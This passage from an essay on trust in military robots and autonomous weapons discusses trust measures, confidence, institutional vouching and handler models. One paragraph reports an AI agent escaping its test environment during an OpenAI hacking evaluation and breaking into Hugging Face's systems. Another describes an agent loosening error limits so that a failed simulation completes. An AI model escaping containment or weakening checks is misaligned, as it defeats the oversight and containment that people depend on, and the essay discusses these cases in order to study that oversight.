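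Ryan could answer that Nguyen has described an unreflective kind of reliance rather than trust. Even if that is right, people do have this attitude, and it differs from the one Lee and See describe. A corporal who has studied the robot's test results, thinks well of it and still watches the verges trusts it by Lee and See's definition but not by Nguyen's.

### Commitments behind the machine

Another reply is that trust does need commitments, but the people behind the machine make them. Nguyen attributes to Sanford Goldberg the view that people can do more than merely rely on designed objects, because they hold the designers to account when the objects fail. Hawley's account fits this reply, since she allows that people can trust groups such as companies. The engineer has committed to testing the detector, and the manufacturer has promised a certain rate of detection. If the engineer skipped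 the test, she has betrayed the soldiers.

But suppose everyone kept their word. The manufacturer promised that the robot would find 93 mines in 100, the engineer tested the detector, and the mine that killed a soldier was one of the other seven. The soldiers were still counting on the robot to have found that mine, so they relied on it for more than anyone had promised them.

Nguyen makes a related objection to Goldberg. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know whether it will hold after years of wear, which the manufacturer's good intentions do not guarantee. Nguyen adds that because machine learning is opaque, designers may be unable to promise how a robot will behave on a particular road.

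Even when a machine works well, the people using it can also give others good reason to distrust it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates people's risk of future illness. If an insurance company uses it to set premiums, customers have reason to distrust it even if independent agencies have certified it, because the company gains when the estimates are too high. Similarly, an officer who wants the road open before dark might tell the engineer to ignore faint signals. The robot would still work as designed, but soldiers who learned of the order would be right to distrust its report.

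So the soldiers can trust the engineer to test the detector and the officer not to rush the search, in every sense of trust the philosophers have proposed. For anything nobody has promised, they can only rely on the robot, whether or not they take what Nguyen calls an unquestioning attitude toward it.

### Performance trust and moral trust

People's use of moral words to judge robots would suggest that trust in machines is more than a prediction that they will work. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman describe starting with 62 words and phrases related to trust. Participants placed each one on a scale between trust that an agent can complete a task and trust that it will not put them at risk. Malle and Ullman expected two groups of words but found four: reliable, capable, ethical and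 sincere. They turned these into a questionnaire with four words for each group, and let people answer "does not fit" to any word.

Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, then tested whether the four ratings respond to different behaviour. They recruited 798 people online and analysed the answers of 759. Each person read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane, and rated it from 0 to 7 on all 16 words. The story then changed one thing about the robot for better or worse, and the person rated it again. For example, an airport robot that picked out suspicious travellers for searches went from completing its task 7 times out of 10 to completing it either 10 times or 4. In another version, it began to disregard the airport's procedures.

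A statistical analysis of which ratings rose and fell together found two main components. One contained all eight words about reliability and capability and explained 35.2 per cent of the variation, while the other contained all eight about ethics and sincerity and explained 29.4 per cent. Ullman and Malle called these capacity trust, now usually known as performance trust, and moral trust.

They claim only partial support for the idea that trust has several dimensions. Changes meant to affect capability and sincerity had little effect on any rating, and ratings often changed in response to something they weren't meant to measure. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 trust-related words into as many as six groups, and their own labels for the groups suggested a fifth dimension, benevolence. But when people rate a particular robot or person, their answers still tend to fall into two groups,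 so they seem to make fewer distinctions than when they sort words.

*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) argues that ratings of written stories may not carry over to real encounters. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) offers a little evidence from a real encounter with a humanoid robot, about 32 centimetres tall, that a hidden operator controlled. After the robot behaved in a way meant to damage trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003) but performance trust did not (p = 0.07). The analysis included only 14 people, so performance trust could easily have fallen too without the study being able to confirm it.

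Many people also doubt that the moral words apply to robots. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, showed people a story in which a robot offers to lead them out of a burning office, away from the exit sign. One group of 21 rated the robot on the moral words and another group of 21 on the performance words. On average, people marked 34.3 per cent of the moral words as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 6.7 per cent of the performance words. Almost half marked "principled" as not applicable.

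These results show how people judge robots, not what robots are like, so they cannot refute Ryan. A soldier might call the robot sincere and mean only that its report matches its sensor reading. If the robot reports "clear" when its sensor is dead, the soldiers may well feel deceived, but any deceit would be the designer's, and only if the designer knew this could happen.

A machine that merits more of one kind of trust can still merit less of the other. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) applies Malle and Ullman's scheme to weapons that choose targets. One system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever checking for civilians nearby. Another, designed to hold fire near civilians, might strike less often, making it less reliable at striking but more ethical. Wood adds that which system people trust depends on the mission, since peacekeepers may distrust a highly lethal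 drone that a regular army unit trusts.

Moral trust in this sense does not require the weapon to have motives. Wood suggests that safeguards can show that the people who deploy a weapon sincerely respect the laws of war. A mine-searching robot could provide similar evidence if its designers made it mark, rather than detonate, any mine close to a house. The robot would open fewer roads before dark, but the family in the house would have some reason to trust the army that sent it.

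## Trust and confidence

A family living beside the mined road did not choose the robot and may know nothing about it. If they expect it to leave them unharmed, Luhmann would say they have confidence in it but do not trust it. Barbara Adams and Bonnie Muir also distinguish the two words, but in different ways, so a soldier's "confidence" in a robot may be any of several attitudes.

### Choice, danger and blame

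Luhmann regards confidence as the normal case. People expect politicians to try to avoid war and cars not to leave the street and hit them on a Sunday walk. They know that such things happen, but they ignore the possibility because it is rare and because they would otherwise have to live in permanent uncertainty.

Trust starts with a decision. Someone who buys a used car may get a bad one. She could avoid that risk by not buying, but then she would have no car. If she understands this and buys anyway, she is showing trust.

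Trust and confidence also differ in where people place the blame when things go wrong. A walker hit by a car blames the driver or bad luck. The buyer of a bad car has to consider that she brought the loss on herself, and she may regret her choice.

Luhmann uses "risk" only for loss that follows from one's own decision, and calls harm from outside "danger". The same missed mine can be a risk for soldiers who decide to walk up the road and a danger for a family who have no other way to reach their well.

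People can move from confidence to trust without any change in the thing they depend on. Luhmann's example is elections, which turn some of people's confidence in politics into trust, at least if their party wins. If they later decide that voting changes nothing, their trust reverts to confidence. Similarly, a conscript may have followed the robot for weeks because he did not think he had a choice. Once he hears that another section refused to follow it and that the section's officer took no action, he has a choice to make, although the robot has not changed.

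Luhmann writes that "if you refrain from action you run no risk", but he later counts losses that result from not acting. The later version is better, because soldiers who refuse to take the road and spend the night in the open have also made a decision they may regret.

Blame is also an unreliable sign of which attitude someone had. The buyer may blame only the dealer, while a conscript who had no choice may blame himself for not shouting a warning. A better test is whether the person saw an alternative.

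### Judging an event and judging a character

Adams distinguishes trust from confidence by the kind of judgement a person makes. A confidence judgement estimates how likely a specific event is from how often such events have happened before. She takes this sense of confidence from experiments by the psychologists Baranski and Petrusic, in which people judged, for example, whether two lines were parallel, then rated their certainty from 0 (sure they were wrong) through 50 (a guess) to 100 (sure they were right).

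A trust judgement also concerns why the trustee behaved as it did and what it is like. Suppose a robot has stopped for children on 19 of 20 occasions. An observer who estimates a 95 per cent chance that it will stop next time has made a confidence judgement. If she concludes that the robot is cautious, and expects it to take care near a school it has never visited, she has gone beyond the evidence and made a trust judgement. Adams adds that emotions and motives influence trust judgements, and that no combination of separate confidence judgements amounts to a trust judgement.

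Adams rejects two simpler distinctions between trust and confidence. Shaw bases confidence on reason and fact, and trust partly on faith. Adams replies that trust can also start from observation. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit says we can have confidence in a bridge but can trust only people. Adams disagrees, since she accepts trust in automation.

Inferring character from behaviour is less reliable with a robot than with a person. Someone who drives carefully may well search for mines carefully too. But a robot's driving software and its mine detector may come from different companies, so its caution around children is little evidence of how well it finds mines.

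Adams also argues that confidence in Baranski's sense depends on the number of pieces of evidence and not on their importance, whereas one serious breach can turn trust into distrust. The published paper then has a note in capitals, presumably left in by mistake, that reads "NOT SURE THAT I AGREE WITH THIS". The doubt seems reasonable, since one important piece of evidence can also change an estimate a great deal. For example, if the robot misses a mine after finding forty, its observed miss rate rises from zero to one in 41.

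Muir, whom Adams quotes, treats confidence as the certainty attached to a prediction. If a robot finds 93 of 100 practice mines, an engineer would predict that it will find 93 per cent in future, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 97 per cent. If it finds 9,300 of 10,000, she would make the same prediction with more confidence, in Muir's sense, because the plausible range narrows to about 92.5 to 93.5 per cent.

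Confidence in Muir's sense need not be favourable. A soldier can be very confident that the robot will miss a plastic mine.

### Four people and one robot

The three accounts differ in how they classify these four people: a commander who chooses to deploy the robot, a conscript ordered to follow it, an engineer who estimates its detection rate from her desk, and a civilian who lives on its route.

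| Person | Luhmann | Adams | What confidence means for Muir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Trust: he could have left the robot in the depot | Trust, if he judges what the robot is like | How sure he is that it will perform |
| Conscript | Confidence, unless he considers refusing | Trust, if he judges what the robot is like | How sure he is of his own prediction |
| Engineer | Neither: she puts a figure on failure and has nothing to lose by it | Confidence | How sure she is of her figure |
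| Civilian | Confidence, if she puts accidents out of her mind | Trust, if she judges what the robot or the army is like | How sure she is that it will not hit her |

Luhmann and Adams disagree most clearly about the conscript and the civilian, who could lose their lives but see no choice. For Adams, trust is relevant to their situation because they face risk, vulnerability and uncertainty and depend on the robot. For Luhmann, they can have only confidence until they see an alternative.

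The engineer is Adams's clearest case of confidence, but in Luhmann's sense she has neither confidence nor trust. She isn't neglecting the possibility of failure, since estimating it is her job, and she isn't risking anything on the robot. If she later signs a certificate that lets soldiers follow the robot, she has made a decision she may regret, and Luhmann would say she trusts the robot.

Confidence in Muir's sense can accompany any of these attitudes. The commander may trust the robot enough to deploy it while being quite unsure how it will perform in mud.

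Adams's account leaves a gap when the commander decides purely on the robot's record. He has not made a trust judgement, because he has inferred nothing about what the robot is like. He does not fit Adams's narrower description of confidence either, because it excludes risk to the person judging, and his soldiers and his career are at stake.

These distinctions are useful in different situations. An inquiry into a soldier's death would need Luhmann's, because it has to establish who had a choice. A test team would need Muir's to decide whether to bury another hundred practice mines. Adams's is useful when the robot goes somewhere new, because it separates what people have observed from what they have inferred.

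### Can there be confidence without risk?

Adams says that trust requires risk and confidence does not, and she reads Luhmann as implying the same. Luhmann does imply this, but only in his narrow sense of risk. He also writes that confidence "emerges in situations characterized by contingency and danger", and the walker on a Sunday afternoon could be killed. If risk means the possibility of loss, the people Luhmann calls confident often face a great deal of it.

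Adams's paper contains two versions of her claim. In one, confidence judgements can involve risk but need not. In the other, a confidence judgement lies "outside the domain of risk to the person making the judgement".

The engineer's case supports the first version. At her desk, she estimates that the robot finds 93 per cent of mines. Then her commander orders her to lead the section up the road. She may want more evidence before she goes, and Adams herself expects people to be more cautious when a decision matters more. But if the engineer keeps the same estimate, based on the same tests, it would be odd to say that the estimate stopped being a confidence judgement when she received her orders.

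Confidence in Adams's or Muir's sense doesn't require risk, as the experiments with parallel lines show. But the family by the road can be confident in Luhmann's sense while facing as much danger as anyone, so an army whose conscripts say in a survey that they are "confident" should not conclude that they have little to lose.

### Institutions that vouch for machines

Few soldiers can judge a robot for themselves, so most depend on the people who tested it, the officials who bought it and the commanders who sent it. In the United States, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the office's mission as providing "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations" of weapons and other systems. Independence matters because officials who have spent years buying a robot may be reluctant to find fault with it.

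Luhmann holds that taking part in large systems such as the economy requires confidence but not trust, because people cannot opt out. A soldier likewise cannot choose another procurement office.

Luhmann also expects a lack of confidence to have different effects from a lack of trust. People without confidence in a system feel alienated and complain, but the system may carry on for some time. People without trust stop doing things that require it. His example is wealthy Brazilians who invested in unneeded apartment blocks instead of industry. Similarly, soldiers who have lost confidence in procurement may complain but keep serving, while soldiers who distrust a robot leave it in the truck whenever they can.

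The two problems can reinforce each other. Soldiers who think the army buys bad equipment may never try a new robot, and so never find out that it works. However, Luhmann notes that people who despise a bureaucracy can still have good experiences with their own doctor or bank. Soldiers may also think little of the procurement office but trust the engineer who runs their robot.

Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, interviewed experts and users from defence, universities and industry about AI in military decision-making. They list five "trust points", which in the mine search would cover these questions:

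- Deployment: should the army use a robot for this task at all?
- Data: did the robot learn from the kinds of mine that the enemy uses here?
- Process: does its software interpret the detector's signals properly?
- Output: is the word "clear" correct for this road?
- Organisation: have the unit and its headquarters changed how they work so that they can use and check the robot?

Balis and O'Neill say that the five levels multiply, so if one is zero, overall trust is zero. If each were 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, overall trust would be only about 0.59. Multiplying the levels makes some sense as advice about when to rely on a machine, since a robot trained on the wrong mines is dangerous however good its headquarters is. It describes people's attitudes less well because, as Luhmann's example of the doctor suggests, someone can think an organisation hopeless and still trust one part of it.

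Soldiers may also transfer their trust in people to the machines those people make or run. A retired French colonel told Balis and O'Neill that parachute regiments lost confidence when the army introduced machines to pack their parachutes. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed, which helped restore confidence. Because he could be given any of the parachutes, the supervisor had a reason to make sure the machine packed them all well.

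An army could do something similar with the mine-searching robot by having its engineer walk a road picked at random from those the robot reported clear. This would give her a reason to supervise every search carefully, but her survival would be weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose one road in ten is mined, each mined road holds one mine, and the robot misses 7 mines in 100. Even if every missed mine on her path went off, she would get through fifty "clear" roads unharmed about two times in three. Balis and O'Neill also expect transferred trust to weaken as AI spreads and fewer users know the people who built it.

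In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that institutions cannot vouch for machines in the way they vouch for people. DeBardeleben observes that confidence in a pilot depends partly on the system that trains pilots and investigates accidents. The pilot knows that carelessness could end her career, and this influences her before she acts. An AI system has no career to lose, and when it does harm, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

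An army that vouches for a human scout can rely partly on his fear of being punished if he only pretends to search. When it vouches for a robot, it can rely only on its tests, its restrictions and its power to withdraw the machine.

DeBardeleben would make up for this with what he calls structural trust, which means limiting what a system can do, recording its actions and making them reversible where possible. The process that proposes an action should also not be the only one to approve and audit it. His subject is scientific computing, where an AI agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation might loosen the error limits so that the run finishes. A separate reviewer whose task is to protect the science is more likely to notice this.

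A soldier who steps on a mine can't undo the decision to walk, but a separate check beforehand could help the section a great deal. Suppose half the roads are mined. As before, if a robot that misses 7 mines in 100 reports "clear", the chance that the road is clear is about 0.935, below the section's threshold of 0.99. If a second detector also misses 7 in 100, but independently, both miss fewer than one mine in 200. If both report "clear", the chance rises to about 0.995, and the section should walk. But if the second detector uses the same sensor and misses the same plastic mines, the chance stays at 0.935. DeBardeleben likewise warns that models trained in similar ways can share blind spots.

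He also accepts that structural trust cannot make up for a badly underestimated risk, and the people who test machines can underestimate risks too. He describes how, in July 2026, an AI agent in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability used an unknown flaw to escape the test environment that OpenAI had relied on to contain it. The agent then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

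An approval can also go out of date. Balis and O'Neill suggest checking an AI system's "continuing trustworthiness", much as air forces keep checking that an aircraft is fit to fly. A certificate issued in March may be poor evidence about a robot that received new software in May. The rules behind an approval can also change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons dates from 2012 and was updated in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that.

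### Why armed forces say "confidence"

Adams reports that people in the military sometimes prefer "confidence" because "trust" sounds "touchy feely". Some military researchers have not separated the two. She cites a 1999 study of soldiers' sense of responsibility that used a single measure for both.

The distinction is also hard to translate. The French summary of Adams's paper uses *confiance* for confidence and *foi* (faith) for trust. But *confiance* is also the ordinary French word for trust, so a French-speaking Canadian soldier might well use it for both.

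Recent American documents use "confidence" to mean several things. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells testers to evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". The word "between" suggests that the system should also have confidence in the user, but the manual mentions only the user's ability to interpret the system's decisions. Its glossary does not define confidence, so a tester could measure whether users understand the system, like it or follow it, and report any of these as confidence.

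The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, describes testing as part of a process that produces equipment "with sufficient confidence to be operated in complex environments". Here confidence is a standard that the evidence must meet before anyone uses the equipment. DOT&E says that new test methods for technologies such as autonomous ships will "contribute to operator confidence", which sounds more like the crew's attitude.

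Some official documents do use the word "trust". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes trust as a human feature that varies from person to person, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Trustworthiness includes performance, safety, reliability and the system's ability to report problems it cannot handle. According to the guidebook, good testing should show when a system works, when it fails and when the result is uncertain, which should help people trust it. The guidebook leaves military leaders to manage differences in experience and personality through education and training.

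This is clearer than the manual's "confidence between the user and the DoD system", because it separates what the robot can do from what soldiers think of it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, uses "justified confidence" alongside trust and trustworthiness. The word "justified" at least makes clear that an operator's confidence is worth having only if there are good grounds for it.

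Confusing these meanings could get soldiers killed. After testing the robot on 10,000 practice mines, an engineer might write that she has high confidence in its detection rate, meaning that she is almost sure it misses about 7 mines in 100. An officer might take this to mean that the robot is safe to follow. But if half the roads are mined and nobody has made a second search, that miss rate is a good reason to keep soldiers off the road.

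## Two arguments that armed robots cannot be trusted

A mine-searching robot does much the same job on every road, so its detection rate on practice mines gives soldiers some idea of how well it will search the next road. Test results are a poorer guide to how well a robot will decide whom to shoot, because the people and places it encounters keep changing. An armed robot guarding those soldiers on the road would watch the fields, decide whether a distant figure is a farmer or a gunman, and fire without human approval. One argument against trusting such a robot concerns the soldiers who walk beside it, and the other concerns the people who live along the road.

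### Thin and thick trust

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that current military practice gives soldiers no way to develop trust in an autonomous weapon. In their slides on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they describe these weapons as systems that find, choose and attack targets without an operator's intervention, respond to changes in their surroundings, and make plans that go beyond the immediate task.

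Thin trust, in their terms, requires knowing what something will do, and it works only in familiar conditions. Thick trust requires knowing why the other party acts as it does, which helps the trustor judge what it will do in conditions that neither of them has met before. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment, which has to be predictable and reliable.
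2. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battle changes quickly and training cannot cover every situation.
3. An autonomous weapon is too adaptive for thin trust, since it may do something new even in familiar surroundings.
4. It is too opaque for thick trust, since it has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, and soldiers are unlikely to know what it has in their place.
5. So soldiers can trust it neither as equipment nor as a comrade, and making it more autonomous makes it harder to trust.

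Roff and Danks limit the conclusion to near-future weapons and to the ways armed forces now buy equipment and train people.

In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher and psychologist Danks gives the example of telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order does not know how the robot will move through the room or whom it will classify as hostile.

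### Limits without predictions

A machine's behaviour can be unpredictable in detail and still have firm limits. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move, but anyone who knows the game knows it will move its bishops only diagonally. Engineers could give the guard robot sixty rounds, lock its gun whenever it leaves the verge, and set it to switch off at dark. The soldiers still could not predict where it would aim next, but they would know that it could not fire a sixty-first shot or pursue anyone into the next village.

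*Meaningful human command* (2023) describes such limits as a contract. On this view, trusting the machine means believing that it will keep to explicit terms, and after an incident investigators can check which term it broke. The chapter acknowledges that a contract may not cover behaviour that nobody designed, and it leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy the law. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, points out that people who talk about trust accept some uncertainty about what an AI system will do, while lawyers ask whether an operator can reliably guide it. A limit on ammunition gives the operator some control even when she cannot predict the next shot.

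Limits on place, time and ammunition depend on things that engineers can check, such as a clock and a magazine, but a rule against shooting civilians depends on the robot's ability to recognise a civilian, which the soldiers doubt. If its software classifies a hoe as a rifle, the robot will follow the rule and still kill a farmer carrying a hoe. Limits can therefore cap deaths from a mistake, but they do little to ensure that the robot shoots the right people.

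This weakens the argument that more autonomy means less trust, but does not refute it. Danks himself says that what matters is predictability "with regard to what you intended". A robot that can move to get a clearer view before it decides moves less predictably than one bolted to a post, but its operator may be better able to predict whether it will spare farmers, which is what the operator cares about. More autonomy reduces trust when it makes that result harder to predict, as it may when the robot also chooses its own targets.

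Wood, who applied the distinction between performance trust and moral trust to weapons, adds that every system is somewhat unpredictable. The laws of war require that soldiers be able to direct a weapon's effects at fighters and away from civilians, so using a fundamentally unpredictable weapon would be illegal. His 2024 article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure. This is a mistake because reliability depends on conditions. A mine detector may work in gravel but not in mud, and the guard robot might tell farmers from gunmen very well at noon in open fields but badly at dusk in an orchard.

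Roff and Danks's claim about ordinary equipment also needs a qualification. A soldier who knows only that her rifle fired a thousand times on a dry range cannot say how it will behave in deep cold, but she can make a fair guess if she also knows that cold thickens the oil and slows the bolt. Her guess uses a mechanical reason, and Roff and Danks accept that equipment has reasons of this kind. A mechanical explanation might similarly help soldiers predict the robot's behaviour. If they know that it picks out people by their body heat, they can expect trouble on an afternoon when the ground is as warm as skin. They gain some of the benefit of thick trust even though the robot has no beliefs or desires.

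Such an explanation stays true only while the robot keeps working in the same way, so the argument is strongest against weapons that learn in service. Roff and Danks distinguish a machine's ability to learn from its ability to plan. If the software does not change after soldiers receive the robot, last month's explanation still holds. If the robot keeps learning during operations, it may rely less on body heat next week without the soldiers or engineers noticing.

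### Do soldiers know their comrades' reasons?

Wood disputes the other half of the comparison, pointing out that people are opaque too. Soldiers cannot see into each other's minds, yet they trust each other in every sense that Malle and Ullman measured, so trust cannot require a clear understanding of how the other party makes decisions.

Suppose a replacement joined the section this morning, and the corporal knows only his name. Roff and Danks could say that she still knows a good deal about his reasons. He wants to live, he would be ashamed to abandon the others, and he has had the same training as she has. From this she can guess what he will do in an ambush neither of them has rehearsed. She may be wrong, since some people freeze, but the guess is much better than nothing.

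A soldier can guess how a recruit will act because the recruit is like her, but she cannot make the same guess about a robot. It may stay in place under fire that would make a recruit run, and it may shoot a boy holding a stick, whom no recruit would mistake for a gunman. Wood seems right that trust does not require transparency, but people who trust one another without it can rely on being alike, and soldiers cannot rely on this with machines.

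Testing might fill part of the gap. Wood thinks people could reasonably call an opaque weapon capable, reliable and even ethical if it worked as intended in a great many trials and always held back when a target was unclear. But trials cover only the conditions that someone thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Danks describes how pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a speed-limit sign, even though nobody has touched the car's software. An enemy could similarly look for a way to carry a rifle so that the guard robot mistakes it for a farm tool. People fall for disguises too, but a trick that works on one robot is likely to work on every robot with the same software.

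Designers can also make a machine less opaque. *Trusting machine intelligence*, by Michael Mayer (2023; not the Mayer who defined trust in 1995), describes a study for the US Defense Department in which a military unit worked with a small robot as a squad member. When the robot displayed its intentions and the logic behind them, its human partners understood it and their situation better. This counts against the claim that soldiers can know nothing of a machine's "why", but it does not show that the display accurately explained why the robot acted as it did. Wood warns that systems that explain themselves can be as opaque in practice as those that don't, and that an explanation helps only people who already have some trust in it. He suggests that soldiers may prefer a machine that explains nothing, because it is then clear that they have to judge for themselves.

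### Three changes to military practice

Roff and Danks propose three changes, and think that armed forces may need all of them.

They would give each weapon a specialist handler, as military dogs have. Michael Mayer describes this person as a liaison officer who works closely with the machine and learns its logic, so that the rest of the unit can trust the machine because they trust the officer. Trust weakens when it is passed on in this way. Suppose a private is 95 per cent sure that the officer is right to trust the robot. Suppose also that the robot has a 99 per cent chance of sparing the farmers if the officer is right, and no chance if the officer is wrong. The private can then be only about 94 per cent sure that the robot will spare them. The arrangement also fails if the officer is wounded, because nobody else in the section knows the machine.

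The whole unit would also train with the weapon, either from basic training onward or on low-stakes missions, so that soldiers could see for themselves what it does. According to Michael Mayer, Roff and Danks caution that the setting may matter, since a training camp differs from an exercise that simulates battle. Recruits at the camp aren't trying to fool the robot, so a unit that has trained only there has seen it only in favorable conditions.

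Finally, they would change how armed forces develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone involved understands the weapons and their uses. Britain has since taken some steps of this kind. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card made with the defence ministry's research laboratory, summarises rules that the ministry published in November 2024. The rules require suitably qualified and experienced staff, designs that operators can understand, and assessment throughout a system's life.

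All three changes would help soldiers predict an autonomous weapon, but it is less clear that they would produce thick trust. A unit that has spent a year with the guard robot may know that it hesitates in low sun and reacts badly to flapping cloth, yet know nothing about anything that could be called its values. If knowing these habits is enough for the soldiers to work with it safely, they have extended thin trust to more conditions, and Roff and Danks's distinction between thin and thick trust is less sharp than their argument requires.

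### Handlers and military dogs

Wood bases his own proposal on this kind of familiarity. He wants people to think of themselves as handlers of opaque weapons, like soldiers who work with combat dogs, instead of as users. A handler cannot read a dog's mind, and the dog may disobey. But after months of working with it, the handler often senses when it is likely to misbehave, and uses that to decide whether to let it off the leash.

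Wood prefers this comparison to two others. Some writers compare autonomous weapons to child soldiers, which he thinks makes the machines seem too erratic and introduces the moral wrong of sending children to fight. Military writers often compare a person and a machine working as one to a centaur. Wood finds this useful but misleading for weapons that may do things no human intended, because a centaur's hind legs do not act on their own.

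Under Wood's proposal, the handler joins while engineers are still training the weapon. She learns what data they use and which mistakes it makes, and she tries to trick it. Wood explains why this stage matters by comparing two Labradors told to fetch. One trained for hunting runs straight at the object, while one trained to guide a blind person first makes sure that the person is safe. Both fetch the object, but only someone who knew their training could predict what each might knock over on the way.

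In the field, an officer may order the handler to use the weapon, but the handler must judge whether using it there would be lawful, and halt the attack if it would put civilians in too much danger. She is accountable for what the weapon does. Afterwards she works with the technicians who look for faults, and has a say in how they retrain the weapon.

Trying to trick the weapon is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because it shows the handler how the weapon fails before an enemy does. Her intuition deserves more caution, because familiarity can increase trust faster than it improves judgement. Wood observes that owners often trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, but he concedes in a note that they don't always predict its behaviour as well as the psychologist. After forty quiet patrols, a handler may feel that she knows the guard robot, even though she has never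 seen how it reacts to a wedding party firing into the air.

A dog also warns its handler naturally, for example by flattening its ears or growling. The robot shows only what its designers chose to display, and it may look no different just before it mistakes a hoe for a rifle. Its handler would do better to watch for bad conditions, such as low sun, than to watch the robot.

Wood concedes several differences between dogs and machines. One is that armed forces may connect many machines to the same software. Suppose a hundred dogs each have an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong person on a given day. The average is one wrongful attack a day, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. Then suppose a hundred robots share a fault that appears in 1 per cent of weather conditions and affects all of them. The average is still one a day, but on one day in a hundred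 there are a hundred wrongful attacks. Wood concludes that people must control such machines far more closely than they control dogs.

Dogs and weapons also make mistakes for different reasons. A dog may err because it is frightened or excited, while a weapon may err because of a programming fault, enemy jamming or training data that someone has tampered with. One mistake by a weapon may therefore point to a fault in the whole system.

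Another difference concerns attachment. Wood quotes a 2009 news report about a bomb-disposal soldier who brought in a wrecked robot with tears in his eyes and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Armies use robots partly to spare soldiers such risks, so a handler who would die for her machine defeats the purpose of having it. Wood suggests keeping the software separate from the vehicle that carries it, so that a handler who loses the vehicle can keep the partner she knows. He expects the balance between bonding and detachment to remain a problem for every new generation of soldiers.

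He also doubts that a machine can be sincere. A dog can show real devotion, and its handler can return it. Engineers can program a robot to show signs of devotion, but handlers who see those signs as programming may trust the robot less because of them.

Wood nevertheless wants handlers to regard these weapons as teammates, whether or not they are agents, because a person who sees a weapon as a mere tool, like a hammer, will be too careless with it. This seems to ask handlers to believe something useful but false. A handler could be just as careful if she thought of the robot, accurately, as a dangerous machine with undiscovered faults.

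Two practical changes could undermine the handler's role. Michael Mayer expects armies to field large numbers of small drones in swarms, and to "retrain" them by updating their software with a few keystrokes. A handler can get to know one dog in a year, but not two hundred drones, or a drone whose software changed last night. Holding her responsible for a failure that no handler could have foreseen would give the army someone to blame without making the weapon safer.

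### Acceptance is more than an engineering problem

Even a handler who knows her weapon well may belong to a unit that does not want it. In *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems*, Galliott (2018) observes that military leaders usually treat trust between soldiers and robots as largely an engineering problem, but he argues that engineering is "merely one part of the challenge".

Some evidence supports him. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members' trust in working with AI depends on a machine's technical specifications, on how effective they think it is, and on regulatory oversight. Engineers can improve the specifications, and a good record may change opinions about effectiveness, but only governments and commanders can supply the oversight. Balis and O'Neill, whose RUSI study counted organisation among its five trust points, add that armed forces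 must change their culture and leadership.

Suppose the guard robot performs perfectly in trials, but the soldiers believe their commanders will blame the nearest private if it kills a child. The soldiers may leave it in the truck. A clear rule about who is responsible for its use might change their minds, but a better camera would not.

Surveys also suggest that soldiers are wary of autonomous weapons. Lushenko found that service members generally doubt the merits of working with these weapons in a war against an opponent of similar strength. Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed Australian officer cadets in 2019 because, they say, nobody had yet considered in depth the views of the junior officers who would bring these systems into service. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a survey by Schneider and MacDonald in which the controllers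 who direct air strikes in support of ground troops tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones. Others in the military say that troops are learning to trust drones.

These answers show what soldiers and cadets are willing to accept, which is Galliott's subject, but not whether their wariness is justified. The controllers may prefer a pilot because pilots perform better, or because a pilot is a person like them. A commander needs to know which, because practice can remedy unfamiliarity, but a drone that performs poorly needs to be replaced with a better one.

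Despite these replies, Roff and Danks's argument still supports a narrower conclusion. Soldiers cannot learn from a good test record what a weapon will do in untested conditions, and they cannot predict it by imagining themselves in the weapon's place, as they do with one another. If an army gives its soldiers only an autonomous weapon and a manual, they have little reason to trust the weapon's choice of targets. The argument does not show that limits, mechanical explanations and long practice can never give them such a reason, or that every increase in autonomy reduces trust.

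### Simpson's argument about civilians

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), an analysis of American, British and Australian defence documents, finds that armed forces also want military personnel, the public and allies to trust their autonomous weapons. It argues that talk of trustworthy weapons draws attention away from whom armies will use them against. That question clearly matters to the family beside the mined road.

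In 2011, the philosopher Thomas Simpson based an argument on civilians like these. He was writing about counter-insurgency, in which an army fights opponents who hide among the population. According to military manuals, an army can win such a war only if it gains civilians' trust, or wins their "hearts and minds".

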